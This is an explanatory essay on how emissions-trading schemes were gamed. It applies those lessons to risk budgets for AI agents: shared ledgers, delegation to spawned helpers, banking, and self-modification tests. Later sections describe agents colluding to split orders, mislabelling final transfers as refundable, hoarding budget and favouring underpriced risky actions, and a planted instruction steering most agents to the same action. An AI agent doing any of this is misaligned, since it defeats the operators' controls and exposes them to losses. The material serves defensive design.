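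Suppose two units each emitted 100 tons in the past, so EPA would offer each 100 allowances. One has since switched to cleaner coal and would now emit 70 tons anyway. The other now runs more and would emit 130. The owner enrolls the first unit in the program, gets 30 spare allowances without cutting anything, and leaves the second unit out. EPA's estimate was right on average, but the errors don't cancel because only the unit with too many allowances joins, a problem economists call adverse selection.

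*Voluntary Compliance with Market-Based Environmental Policy* (Montero, 1999) used 1995 data to test for adverse selection among units that could voluntarily join the US Acid Rain Program. According to the working-paper version, 182 of 620 eligible units joined. Their combined emissions fell from 1.38 million tons in 1985 to 0.97 million in 1993, before joining could have affected them. Over the same period, emissions from the units that stayed out rose from 2.10 million to 2.51 million tons.

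In 1995 the volunteers received 1.33 million allowances and emitted 0.85 million tons. Montero estimates that they would have emitted 1.08 million tons if they had not joined, so joining cut emissions by about 226,000 tons and about 250,000 of the allowances were excess, with a range of roughly 100,000 to 400,000. He found that excess allowances mattered most in owners' decisions to join, though low cleanup costs and a chance to avoid stricter nitrogen oxide limits later also led some to join. In his model, a typical coal unit had a 32% chance of joining, which rose to 84% when its excess allowances increased by one standard deviation.

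Montero calculated that companies saved about $17 million by making cuts at cheaper units and $32 million by using excess allowances to avoid cuts. He put the discounted harm at about $51 million, slightly more than the combined savings, if companies used the excess allowances in 2000 and each extra ton did $300 worth of harm. At EPA's much higher estimate of $2,326 per ton, the loss would be several hundred million dollars.

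EPA had already tightened the rule after environmental groups objected. At first it based allowances on the lower of a unit's actual and permitted emission rates in 1985. It then added two more rates, including the actual rate around 1990, and used the lowest of the four. This reduced allowances for units that had cut their emission rates by 1990, but not for those that later switched to western coal as it became cheaper. Montero therefore thinks that much of the loss was hard to foresee, and that voluntary entry can still be worthwhile if the regulator designs it carefully.

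### Credits for destroying waste gas

An offset credit pays for a reduction outside the cap, so its value depends on an estimate of what the seller would otherwise have emitted. A seller who can raise that estimate can sell more credits.

HFC-23 is a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. It warms the climate about 12,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide (Yeo, 2015, *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*). A factory that burned one tonne could therefore earn about 12,000 credits. At €20 each, they would be worth €240,000, far more than the cost of burning the gas, so factories had a reason to produce more of it.

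Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories in developing countries could sell such credits through the Clean Development Mechanism. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that factories produced significantly less of the waste gas HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. The mechanism's rules also seemed to be the main influence on how much refrigerant they made. He proposed a strict benchmark for the amount of waste that could earn credits. If the benchmark were 1% of refrigerant output, a factory whose waste reached 3% would earn credits for only the first percentage point.

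In 2015, Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found a similar pattern in Russia, where factories sold credits through Joint Implementation, a separate Kyoto scheme that let each host country approve its own projects. Yeo reports that three of the four factories they studied had lost their safeguards against this kind of abuse and that the fourth had never had any. At one factory, waste sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas, rose from 2% of useful production to 16.9% once it could earn credits, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Schneider estimates that 28 to 33 million of the 54 million credits issued to the factories were excess.

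The factories destroyed the extra gas, so it did little damage. The damage came when a company or country bought a credit and emitted another tonne of carbon dioxide instead of cutting its own emissions. Normally a country that sold a false Joint Implementation credit would have had to make up for it, because the sale used up part of its own Kyoto limit. But Russia's industry had collapsed after the Soviet Union broke up, leaving its emissions so far below its limit that it had plenty to spare.

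The problem went beyond waste gas. Yeo describes a parallel study by Schneider and Kollmuss, which raised serious concerns about more than 80% of the credits from Russia and Ukraine, the two countries that had issued 90% of all Joint Implementation credits. The study suggests that the scheme may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes. Companies in the EU system had used more than 560 million of these credits, which may have weakened the system's target by 400 million tonnes. These figures depend on judgements about what would have happened at each project without the payment, so they are much less certain than the measured jump in waste gas.

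Only 3% of Joint Implementation credits came from projects with international oversight. Starting in 2013, the EU barred credits from HFC-23 destruction, but companies had already used many of them by then.

### False data, stolen allowances and tax fraud

In China's national carbon market, which opened in 2021, power stations calculate their emissions from the amount of coal they burn and its carbon content. Plants that did not measure carbon content in a laboratory had to use a deliberately high default value, so a low laboratory result could save a plant a lot of money. In March 2022 the environment ministry accused several consulting, testing and verification firms of misconduct that included tampering with coal samples and test reports. The ministry also lowered the default value, which reduced the gain from cheating, and a 2024 regulation increased the fines.

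Such fraud lets plants emit tonnes that no allowance covers. It is unclear how many tonnes the fraud hid in China. Because a false laboratory report looks like a precise measurement, a regulator may not know that its data are wrong. The regulator in Santiago, by contrast, knew that it could not observe how long each boiler ran.

Using a credit twice has the same effect as hiding a tonne of emissions. In 2010 Hungary's government sold offset credits that Hungarian companies had already surrendered to cover their emissions. The Kyoto rules allowed this because Hungary could give up other Kyoto units instead, but the EU system barred companies from using the credits again. Some of the credits came back to a European exchange, where buyers could not easily tell them from unused ones. The exchange suspended trading, and the EU changed its registry rules to keep surrendered credits from returning.

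Stealing allowances costs their owners money but does not raise the total emissions allowed, because each stolen allowance still covers only one tonne. In January 2011 the European Commission stopped transfers between accounts after thieves had taken about 2 million allowances, worth roughly €30 million, from national registries. The registries reopened after improving their security, and the EU later replaced them with a single registry that delays many transfers, giving owners time to notice a theft.

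A much more expensive fraud exploited value-added tax. From 2008 to 2010 criminals bought allowances tax-free from another EU country, sold them at home with tax added, and disappeared without paying the tax. On a €15 allowance with 20% tax, they kept €3, and they could repeat the fraud with the same allowance. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in December 2009 that governments had lost about €5 billion in 18 months. Governments stopped the fraud by exempting allowances from the tax or making the buyer pay it directly to the government. The fraud greatly inflated trading volumes but left the cap intact, because it created no allowances.

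### Withholding allowances to raise the price

A company with enough allowances can legally raise their price by selling fewer of them, a strategy the economist Robert Hahn analysed in 1984. In the earlier two-plant example, each plant starts with 50 allowances. Suppose the plant that can cut emissions more cheaply is the only seller and can choose how many to sell.

| | Competitive market | Single seller |
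|---|---|---|
| Allowances sold | 25 | 14.3 |
| Price | 75 | 107 |
| Seller's gain from trading | 312 | 714 |
| Total cost of cuts | 3,750 | 3,980 |

The seller more than doubles its gain, and the total cost of cuts rises by 6%. Total emissions remain at 100 tons, because the seller uses the allowances it withholds and makes fewer cuts of its own. If the government had given the cheap plant only 25 allowances, the number it uses in the competitive market, the plant would have had no reason to trade. So the initial allocation matters when one company can influence the price, contrary to Montgomery's result.

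Saving also lets a large holder keep allowances back for years. Matti Liski and Juan-Pablo Montero showed in 2011 that a company can keep the price up by selling slowly, as the owner of a large mine can, but only if it has more allowances than it will need. Jiang, Feng and Li (2021), in *Market Power, Intertemporal Permits Trading, and Economic Efficiency*, compared a single seller in markets with and without saving and borrowing. In their model, neither market reaches the lowest cost, but the distortion is smaller when companies can move allowances between years.

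Jiang and colleagues assume that everyone knows everyone else's costs, and most of the research they review is also theoretical. The evidence that companies have manipulated allowance prices in this way is therefore much weaker than the evidence that cement plants gamed the thresholds. Withholding is also hard to detect, because a company that holds allowances back to raise the price looks just like one saving them for a tighter cap. Ellerman and Montero judged the Acid Rain Program's first-phase bank to be about the right size, which gives little reason to suspect large-scale hoarding there. California's holding limits guard against hoarding without requiring the regulator to prove intent.

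### Moving emissions outside the cap

A company can also meet a cap by moving the activity to a place the cap does not cover. This is called leakage, and it can happen without dishonesty. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative caps carbon dioxide from power stations in a group of northeastern states. When Schmalensee and Stavins reviewed it in 2015, New York was a member and neighbouring Pennsylvania was not. If allowances make electricity from New York more expensive, suppliers buy more from Pennsylvania. Their review cites a study which found that leakage could reach about 50% if the cap were fully binding. For every ten tons that New York's plants cut, Pennsylvania's plants would then emit up to five tons more. The 50% figure is a model's prediction, and for most of the programme's early years the cap was too loose to test it.

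California tried to prevent such leakage by covering all electricity sold in the state, wherever it comes from. But suppliers can rearrange their contracts. For example, a company in another state might own a coal plant that supplies California and a hydroelectric plant of the same size that supplies Nevada. If it swaps the two contracts, California buys the hydroelectric power and Nevada buys the coal power. California's recorded emissions fall, although both plants run as before. Schmalensee and Stavins consider this a serious risk for the state's programme.

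The Acid Rain Program had a similar problem in its first phase, because a company could shift generation from its covered units to its uncovered ones. A company whose covered units burned less fuel than in 1985–1987 had to account for the difference, for instance by giving up allowances. The units mostly burned more fuel than in those years, and Montero reports that companies gave up only 3,426 allowances under this rule in 1995. In the second phase, little generation remained outside the cap for companies to shift to. Schmalensee and Stavins recommend covering every significant source in an industry, but a single state cannot do this when its electricity comes from a regional grid.

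### How trading and banking spread an error

Suppose a regulator mistakenly gives a plant 30 more allowances than it needs. If the plant can neither sell nor save them, they expire and nobody emits anything extra. If it can sell them, another plant may emit 30 more tons, perhaps in another country. If the buyer can save them, those emissions may come ten years later, after the regulator has corrected the allocation rule.

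Montero's 250,000 excess allowances made up about 7% of the allowances companies had banked by the end of 1995, and companies could use them in any later year. The Russian credits affected future years less directly, because European companies that surrendered them could save their own allowances for later. Nobody could tell from a saved allowance whether its owner had cut emissions or used a worthless credit. The extra supply also lowered the price, which gave honest companies less reason to cut emissions.

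A regulator that discovers the error could cancel the false allowances, but by then someone may have bought them in good faith. If buyers fear cancellation, they must investigate where each allowance came from before paying for it, which makes trading slow and expensive. It is easier to recover the same number of allowances from the market as a whole. The EU's Market Stability Reserve eventually removed far more allowances than the doubtful credits had added. By then the Russian factories had been paid, and the removal left governments with fewer allowances to sell and all companies with a tighter market.

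## Transferring risk budgets between AI agents

In December 2004 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, proposed rationing access to secrets by risk. Their report called the existing system of classification and clearances "broken", according to the Federation of American Scientists (2004). A clearance determines which documents an official may read, but it doesn't limit the total risk that officials create. JASON wanted each act of access to count against the ration according to the chance that it would lead to a leak. The Washington Times (2004) reported that reading a document once on a secure screen would count as less risky than receiving a paper copy.

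The price would be in risk tokens. Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi's *Trading in Risk* (2007) reports that JASON defined one token as the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance read one document on screen for one day. The cost of an access is its risk multiplied by the damage a leak would do. If a paper copy is five times as likely to leak and the document is three times as damaging, the copy costs 15 tokens. An organisation caps the total harm it expects by limiting the number of tokens it issues.

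JASON favoured letting managers pass tokens down the hierarchy and grant requests for more, and mentioned markets only as a possibility. Molloy and colleagues designed such a market. When an employee asks for a document, the system quotes a price in tokens. The employee can pay it, choose a less risky form of access, or bid for more tokens in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both post prices, as on a stock exchange. Employees pay each other in an internal currency. Security officers periodically issue new tokens, up to the organisation's risk tolerance.

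Molloy and colleagues simulated this market and compared it with three kinds of fixed allotment: equal shares, shares based on clearance level, and shares proportional to each employee's trustworthiness. The simulated employees bid at random, but never at a price where they expected a loss.

| Way of distributing tokens | Share of tokens used |
|---|---|
| Calculated optimum | 98–99% |
| Market | 92–95% |
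| Fixed allotments | about 15% |

Under fixed allotments, many employees had too few tokens for the documents they wanted, while others had tokens to spare. The simulation probably exaggerates this problem, because each employee had to request documents in a set order and so could not skip a document that required many tokens to read one that required few. Because tokens went unused, the organisation also took less risk, using about a sixth as much of the permitted risk as it did under the market. An organisation that preferred fixed allotments could issue more tokens until the total risk was the same, which would reduce the market's advantage.

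### Defences that depend on wages

An employee could buy up tokens and refuse to sell them to coworkers. Molloy and colleagues would discourage this by tying pay to everyone's profits in the market, so that anyone who blocked a valuable use of tokens would lose money too. The system could also charge employees who hoarded tokens a higher price for access.

Molloy and colleagues suggest paying each employee according to how much they outperform others in the same kind of job, to prevent employees from fixing prices together. If all of them raise their profits equally, nobody's pay changes. But this gives employees a reason to hold their colleagues back, which the pay scheme against hoarding is meant to prevent.

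Spies are harder to deter because someone outside the organisation is paying them. Molloy and colleagues propose asking employees to forecast their market profit and deducting pay in proportion to the square of the error. If the deduction is 1% of the squared error, a spy who forecasts a profit of 100 but makes only 20 would lose 64. A foreign intelligence service could easily cover that loss, but the wrong forecast would still give auditors a reason to investigate. Molloy and colleagues argue for these defences but did not simulate any of them.

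Software agents have no salary to lose, but a developer could reward an agent during training for increasing the whole organisation's profit. The agent may not behave the same way once deployed, however. An attacker can also hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, and if the agent follows them, it will serve the attacker regardless of what its training rewarded. Fifty copies of the same model may also respond to a price in the same way, so they could have the effect of a cartel without communicating.

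The defences that don't depend on pay are easier to apply to AI. A trusted system can set how many tokens each action requires, make each token valid only once, require more tokens from agents that hoard them, and log every trade.

### One ledger for fifty purchasing agents

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested a shared ledger in a simulation of 50 AI agents that buy supplies for one company. Each agent handles one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it can buy. The company can recover 75% of a purchase's value on average, and it tolerates at most $250,000 of unrecoverable exposure in a trading day. During 5% of the day, a supplier's price alert makes every agent a hundred times as likely to propose a purchase.

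When the agents had only individual limits, they collectively exceeded the company's total tolerance in all 300 runs, although no agent broke its own limit. The excess grew with the number of agents because that total stayed the same.

| Number of agents | Loss with individual limits, as a multiple of tolerance | Loss with a shared ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.4 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 0.48 |

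Before an agent can buy, the shared ledger deducts 52% of the purchase's value from the company's $250,000 loss limit, and it blocks the purchase if too little is left. Losses are at or below 52% of a purchase's value in 95% of cases. Because they average 25%, using the whole limit leads to an average loss of about $120,000, or 48% of the limit. None of the 300 runs with 50 agents exceeded the limit.

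Deducting the charge in advance matters because a company can see losses too late to stop at its limit. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried a rule that stopped all purchases once measured losses reached the limit. The final loss was 1.03 times the tolerance if the company saw losses immediately, but 2.2 times if it saw them one-twentieth of a day late.

The ledger approved all the routine purchases before the alert but only 14% of those the alert prompted. It approves purchases in the order they arrive, so a trivial order can use up budget that a valuable one needs later. If agents could sell their place in the budget, the valuable order might get through, but Mohammadi and Bindschaedler did not study trading.

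### How agents could evade the limits

Agents can evade individual limits by splitting a large order into small ones. In the simulation, colluding agents tried to move $1.5 million this way. Individual limits let the whole amount through, and the loss reached 3.9 times the company's tolerance. The shared ledger let through only $459,000, however finely the agents split the transfer, because ten small orders use as much of the budget as one large order of the same total value.

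This protected the company's limit but still let the attackers take much of the budget. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler capped each agent at 5% of the budget, the attackers moved only $200,000. The total stayed within the limit even with 40 colluding agents. Such a cap works like California's limit on how many allowances one company may hold.

Misdescribing an action is a more effective attack. The ledger deducts less from the risk budget for a refundable payment than for a final one, because the company can recover more of the money. When colluding agents reported final transfers as refundable, they moved $1 million and the company exceeded its tolerance in 77% of runs.

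Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's remedy is a trusted registry that classifies each action by the tool and type of request and ignores the agent's own label. If the registry cannot identify an action, it deducts from the risk budget the largest amount that might apply. The 77% result shows what can happen when this classification fails.

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, also classifies actions by the tool's specification, but payments below a fixed cap carry no charge unless they commit an outside party. An agent might therefore try to split a large refund into small uncharged ones, much as cement companies adjusted their output to thresholds. Chen cites a companion paper for a proof that splitting brings no advantage within a single account. Another paper, still in preparation, addresses the case of an operator who controls several accounts.

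Even honest agents can exceed the limit if one event makes all their purchases riskier. In another test, the price alert also reduced the average recovery from 75% to 25%. At a charge of 52%, the budget covers purchases worth about $481,000. The company would lose $120,000 of that at a 75% recovery and $361,000 at a 25% recovery. It exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs, although the normal charge had been applied to every purchase.

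Raising the charge during the alert helped only if the ledger reacted almost immediately. With a delay of a tenth of the alert's length, the company still exceeded its tolerance in 39% of runs. With a delay of a fifth, the higher charge made no difference.

A single trigger can realistically affect many agents at once. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined recorded tests in which agents working on different tasks encountered the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of the agents then took the same external action.

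### Passing on a budget without copying it

An AI agent can create other agents to help with a task, and those agents can create more. If each one receives a copy of its parent's budget, the total grows with every new agent. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that may spend 100 units and is replaced by two modified versions of itself. If both inherit the full budget, they can spend 200 units between them, so the original's budget must be divided between its successors. Restoring an earlier version of an agent must also not restore the budget it has already spent. Otherwise an agent could spend the same units repeatedly, as buyers might have used Hungary's resold carbon credits twice.

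Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, proposes a scheme for such families of agents called Progressive Risk Vesting. (This is Molly Wang, not Zhu's co-author.) The first agent starts with a budget δ, the highest acceptable chance of a catastrophe during the whole task. Before agent *i* takes a dangerous action, the gatekeeper deducts a charge a(i) from the budget. That charge must be at least the probability of catastrophe given everything known at the time, including the reason the agent chose that action. If the charges never add up to more than δ, the chance of any catastrophe is at most δ:

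P(any catastrophe) ≤ Σ P(i causes one) = Σ E[P(i causes one | history)] ≤ E[Σ a(i)] ≤ δ

The first step holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. The second averages each action's risk over everything that could have happened before it. The last two use the requirements that each charge covers the action's risk and that the total stays within the budget. Nobody has to know in advance how many agents there will be.

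By the same reasoning, an agent can pass on part of its budget, as long as the amounts it spends and gives away total no more than it had. An agent with a 1% risk budget could spend 0.2%, give 0.5% to one helper and 0.3% to another, and the total would still be 1%. If it spent 0.2% and gave each helper the full remaining 0.8%, the three agents could create a total risk of 1.8%.

Wang's scheme deducts from an agent's risk budget only when the agent is about to do something that could cause the catastrophe. An agent working in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it cannot cause that harm, uses none of the budget. Suppose a task has a budget of 5% and any final action uses 1%. If the 1% is deducted whenever a helper is created, the first agent can create only five helpers and choose the best of their proposals. If it is deducted only for the chosen proposal, the agent can create many more.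 In Wang's simulation, the best number of helpers under this second rule was 14, and the average result was worth 5.75% more after computing costs. If the sandbox fails to prevent the harm, the helpers take risks that are not counted against the budget.

Wang also models a case in which agents authorise others to act but share no budget. Each authorised agent has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and authorises a random number of others.

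| Average number of agents that each agent authorises | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2% |
| 1.0 | 9.7% |
| 1.4 | 51.9% |

If each agent authorises an average of 0.6 others, the chain contains 2.5 agents on average, so a 0.5% risk of catastrophe per agent gives a total risk of about 1.25%. At an average of 1.4, the chain can continue forever, and the chance of a catastrophe stays at about 51% even if each agent's risk falls to 0.001%. These figures are only illustrative, because real chains are finite and their agents often share the same faults. But making each agent safer may not be enough if agents can authorise others without limit.

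The proof covers the chance of at least one catastrophe, but not how many occur or how large they are. If ten copies of a model share a flaw, one event could make all of them fail. A budget measured in expected losses would count every failure, but its charges need to reflect the common cause, as the purchasing simulation shows.

### When the riskiest actions get the budget

Wang's most important condition is that each charge must account for how agents choose their actions. Suppose half of all possible actions carry no risk and half carry a 0.2% risk of catastrophe. The gatekeeper cannot tell them apart, so it charges 0.1% for each, which is correct on average. A budget of 1% then allows ten actions. If agents choose at random, about five of the ten are risky and the chance of a catastrophe is about 1%. If all ten are risky, the chance is 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or about 2%, but the ledger still records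 1%.

Trade can cause this kind of selection. Say one agent has only safe actions, worth $600 each, and another has only risky ones, worth $1,000 each. Each starts with enough budget for five actions. The second agent offers $800 for each 0.1% unit of budget, and the first sells all five of its units. The total value of the actions rises from $8,000 to $10,000, but the chance of a catastrophe doubles, even though neither agent has lied or exceeded its budget.

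The result depends on which actions are more valuable. If the safe actions were worth $1,000 and the risky ones $600, trade would go the other way and reduce the risk to zero. Similarly, in Montero's model of Santiago's boilers, permits raise or lower emissions depending on how firms' production and cleaning costs are related. There is reason to expect trade between AI agents to increase risk, because skipping a safety check or using a more powerful tool often gets a task done faster, so an agent that values results will pay more for the budget to do it.

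A factor of two is also far from the worst case. Suppose one action in a hundred has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rest carry no risk. The average risk is again 0.1%, so a 1% budget again allows ten actions. If agents use the whole budget on dangerous actions, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

The problem also arises without trade. A parent agent might ask permission for its helpers' most difficult proposals because the easy ones need no dangerous action. Those helpers may already have filtered their own helpers' proposals in the same way. Owners who brought mainly over-allocated units into the Acid Rain Program also exploited estimates that were right only on average. But trade makes the problem worse, because an agent with underpriced actions can use other agents' budgets as well as its own.

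A cautious gatekeeper could count every action as a 0.2% risk. A 1% budget would then allow only five actions, and the total risk would stay within the budget whichever actions the agents chose. If half of them were safe, the true risk would be only 0.5%, so the developer would forgo useful work. In the example with a 10% risk, the gatekeeper would count each action as ten times the whole budget, and it would have to refuse every action until it could tell which ones were dangerous.

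A better estimate would use the same information as the agents. If an agent knows which actions are risky, the gatekeeper should examine how it knows, or at least treat its willingness to bid for more budget as a warning, though a weak one, since the agent may have valuable work to do. Wang suggests testing charges under the same selection process that the developer will use in practice. In the example, a test on randomly chosen actions would not reveal the error. Even with the right sample, 1,000 approved actions would produce two failures on average instead of one, so the developer would need thousands of realistic simulations to detect the error.

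### Pooling, delegation and open trade

Agents can share a risk budget without trading it. With pooling, all agents draw on one account and none of them owns a share. A developer doesn't need to predict which agent will need the budget, and the ledger can enforce the total limit directly. But one agent can use up what the others need. When a rogue group of agents drew on the common account in Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, an innocent group could carry out only 48% of its work. Capping each group at 60% of the total raised this to 89%. The two caps add up to 120%, so some of the budget can still go to whichever group needs it, and the overall limit still holds.

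With one-way delegation, an agent passes part of its budget to helpers it creates, and the helpers cannot sell it. The parent agent usually knows what each helper is for, and the developer can use the ledger to trace every unit back to the original budget. If a helper misbehaves, the developer can cut off that helper and any agents it has authorised. Delegation also limits the damage from underpriced risks, because a helper cannot buy budget from agents working on unrelated tasks. But one helper may have to stop for lack of budget while another has some left over. Letting helpers return unused budget to their parent would reduce this waste without increasing the total.

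Open trade lets any agent sell budget to any other. It is most useful when no central decision-maker knows which actions are worth the most, as in the organisation that Molloy and colleagues simulated, where employees knew the value of a document better than their managers did. A developer that runs all the agents needs a market less, since it can ask them to report the expected value of each action and allocate the budget itself.

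Wang shows that, in a simplified model, such a developer can get the main benefit of a market by setting a price for risk, without any agent owning or selling part of the budget. Suppose three agents request actions worth $12,000, $8,000 and $3,000, which would use 0.4%, 0.2% and 0.3% of the budget. The actions are then worth $3,000, $4,000 and $1,000 per 0.1%. If the developer has 0.6% available and sets the price at $2,000 per 0.1%, the first two requests qualify and use all of it.

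An agent could still exaggerate the value of its action to get approval, so the developer has to check the results afterwards. The price also doesn't solve the selection problem, because an action whose true risk is twice its charge looks twice as good a use of the budget as it is, and the developer will choose it over safer ones. Any transfer, like a new action, therefore needs a charge based on what the recipient will do with the budget. A market where agents traded freely and the gatekeeper checked only balances would lack that safeguard.

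## Saving and borrowing AI risk budgets over time

An agent can also keep its whole risk budget and move part of it from one date to another. Suppose a gatekeeper gives an agent one unit of budget a day for 30 days. The gatekeeper could make unused units expire each night, or limit only the total used over any 30 consecutive days. It could also let the agent save unused units, or use later units early as long as it has used no more than 30 by the last day.

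| Rule | Largest exposure in one day | Earliest day for it | Most in the 30 days | Most in the next 30 days, after an idle month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily expiry | 1 | Day 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Moving 30-day total | 30 | Day 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Full banking | 30 | Day 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Borrowing within the month | 30 | Day 1 | 30 | 30 |

All four rules allow the same monthly total, but only daily expiry stops the agent from using it all at once. Daily expiry also rules out any action that needs two units, however valuable.

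The moving total allows some hidden borrowing. On day 1 the agent has no past use to count, so it can use 30 units even though the gatekeeper has issued only one. The gatekeeper can prevent this by opening the account as if the agent had used one unit on each of the previous 29 days.

If a unit is a small chance of catastrophe and the risk estimates are accurate, using 30 units in one day is in theory no worse than using one a day for a month. Suppose instead that an agent gets one unit a day, the estimates are ten times too low, and the developer finds out on the evening of day 5. Under daily expiry or banking, the agent has used at most five units, so it has created at most 50 units of real risk. Under borrowing, it may have used all 30 of the month's units and created 300. Banking is dangerous too, because an agent that has saved for a month can use 30 units in an afternoon, before anyone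 can react.

### Renewal and approval

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler note that short budget periods limit sudden bursts, while longer ones limit slow campaigns. When they spread a harmful campaign over three budget periods in a purchasing simulation, 72% of it got through because each period began with a fresh budget.

They also tried a single limit for all three periods, set at 1.5 times the company's loss tolerance. It either blocked ordinary work or made no difference. Judging from the simulation's other figures, ordinary purchases would exhaust this limit during the second period at the usual charges, because they use about 85% of each period's budget. If the ledger counted average losses instead, three fully used budgets would total only 1.44 times the tolerance, so the limit would rarely matter. At the usual charges, a useful limit would have to be between 2.55 and 3 times one period's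 budget, which leaves little room for error in forecasting ordinary demand.

Short periods also have a drawback. Once a price alert had led the agents to use up the budget, even ordinary purchases had to wait for the next period. A larger budget would leave more for later, but when the budget was twice the tolerance, losses exceeded the tolerance in up to 33% of runs. Borrowing all of the next period's budget would likewise double the current one, and would leave nothing for the next period.

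The gatekeeper could instead send blocked purchases to a person. When that person could approve up to 50 per period, 93% of the work after the burst went ahead. This added $75,000 of exposure, or 30% of the company's tolerance. The ledger records such exposure as a separate exception and leaves the ordinary budget unchanged.

Approval has a clear advantage over borrowing because a reviewer sees the action first and can refuse a purchase prompted by a false alert, leaving the next period's budget intact. But approval adds to the total, whereas an agent that borrows $75,000 has $75,000 less later. Approving $75,000 in each of 20 periods would add $1.5 million. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's measure of failure excludes approved losses, so it would not reflect this increase.

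The 93% figure also measures only how much work resumed. Fifty reviews of five minutes each take over four hours, and a tired reviewer might approve a harmful purchase. A developer could combine the two methods by having a person approve each exception and then deducting it from later budgets in the ledger. The deductions could recover this debt unless the developer raised the later budgets to compensate, whereas nobody could collect Canada's debt under the Kyoto Protocol.

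### Making stockpiles expensive

An agent that can save may build up enough budget for one very damaging action. Molloy and colleagues would charge hoarders higher prices, based on how many tokens an employee has bought or carried over, but they leave the formula open. One possibility is to multiply every price by 1 + s/100, where s is the number of tokens the employee holds.

| Tokens held | Prices multiplied by | Normal price of the costliest access the holder can afford |
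|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.25 | 20 |
| 100 | 2 | 50 |
| 300 | 4 | 75 |
| 900 | 10 | 90 |

Unlike flow control in the nitrogen oxide market, this formula sets a firm maximum. Nobody can save enough for access with a normal price of 100, however long they wait.

The rule treats an employee who saves tokens for one important document the same way it treats a spy. It is also weaker against groups. One person with 900 tokens can buy access worth 90, but nine people with 100 tokens each can buy access worth 450 in total. They still can't buy the most damaging document, but they can do a lot of moderate damage. An AI agent that can copy itself could easily form such a group, so the ledger would have to treat all its copies as one holder.

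### Earning budget through success

Statisticians already use a bankable budget for errors. Suppose an internet company tests hundreds of changes to its website, one after another. For each change, it calculates the probability of a result at least as good if the change had no effect, and adopts the change if that probability is below a chosen level. At a level of 5%, the company adopts about one in 20 of the useless changes it tests. After enough tests, it will almost certainly have made at least one such false discovery.

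The strictest remedy, called alpha-spending, works like Wang's budget for families of agents. The significance levels of all the tests add up to at most 5%, so the chance of even one false discovery is also at most 5%. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (Ramdas, Yang and colleagues, 2017) notes that this method typically makes very few discoveries when there are many tests, because each test gets so little of the budget.

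In 2008 Foster and Stine proposed alpha-investing, which lets the company earn more budget by making discoveries. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) sets out the rule. A company that wants roughly 5% of its discoveries at most to be false can start with a balance, called alpha-wealth, of 0.05. After a test at level *a*, the balance changes by

−*a*/(1 − *a*) if the test finds nothing

+0.05 (at most) if it makes a discovery

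Discoveries earn budget because the rule limits the ratio of false discoveries to all discoveries, so twenty genuine discoveries leave room for one false one. Strictly, the rule limits a ratio of two averages. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) warns that this ratio is not directly tied to the outcome of any single series of tests.

Suppose the company divides its starting balance equally among five tests of useless changes. Each test has a level of just under 1%, and the chance of at least one false discovery is about 5%. If the company makes ten genuine discoveries first, its balance grows to 0.55. It can then run the same five tests at a level of 9.9% each, which raises the chance of at least one false discovery to 41%. The overall ratio is still acceptable, because the company expects about half a false discovery alongside ten genuine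 ones. But the earlier discoveries don't lower the risk for someone who relies on the latest result.

Ramdas and colleagues call this piggybacking. In their simulations, the share of false discoveries rose sharply when a period with many real improvements was followed by one with few. In *Cost-aware Generalized α-investing for Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022), one investing rule made eight false discoveries after conditions changed, while a version that took the cost of testing into account avoided them. The opposite problem, alpha-death, occurs when a long series of useless changes drains the balance, so the company can detect almost no real improvements.

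Ramdas and colleagues' remedy is to reduce the weight of old earnings and old discoveries by a fixed fraction at each step. If 99% of the weight remains after each step, an old gain loses half its value in 69 steps. When the balance gets too low, the company stops testing until its old record carries little weight, and then starts again with a fresh balance. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) adapts the testing rules so that this gradual discounting prevents alpha-death.

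Some researchers use similar budgets to decide whether an AI system may adopt a change to itself. Here, the level of a test is the accepted chance of adopting a change that is not a real improvement. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) deducts only *a*/(R + 1) from the budget for a test at level *a*, where R is the number of changes already accepted. With a 10% budget spread evenly over ten rounds, the first change is tested at a level of 1%. If the system passes the first nine tests, the same deduction allows the tenth change to be tested at 10%, unless a separate maximum applies. A mistake may also matter more by then, because the system is more capable.

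*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) gives each successive change an agent makes to itself a smaller share of a fixed risk budget, and successful changes add nothing to that budget. *SGM* (2025), which also proposes a fixed budget for self-modification, notes that in earlier work, good changes became harder to approve as the budget ran out.

A fixed budget is nevertheless the better choice for catastrophes. A thousand safe actions don't make up for one catastrophe the way twenty good website changes make up for a bad one, and the harm from a catastrophe doesn't fade after 69 steps. If an agent's good record is evidence that its actions are less risky than the gatekeeper thought, the gatekeeper should deduct less from the budget for those actions. This is different from rewarding the agent with permission to take more risk.

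### When models, tools or estimates change

Rule changes made the Acid Rain Program's saved allowances almost worthless. Saved AI risk budgets have a different problem, which is that the savings may never have existed because the risk of each action was underestimated. Suppose an agent has a budget of 1% and takes 500 actions, and the gatekeeper deducts 0.001% for each. The agent appears to have saved 0.5%. If the developer later learns that each action carried a risk of 0.003%, the agent had actually used 1.5% and should have stopped long before its last action.

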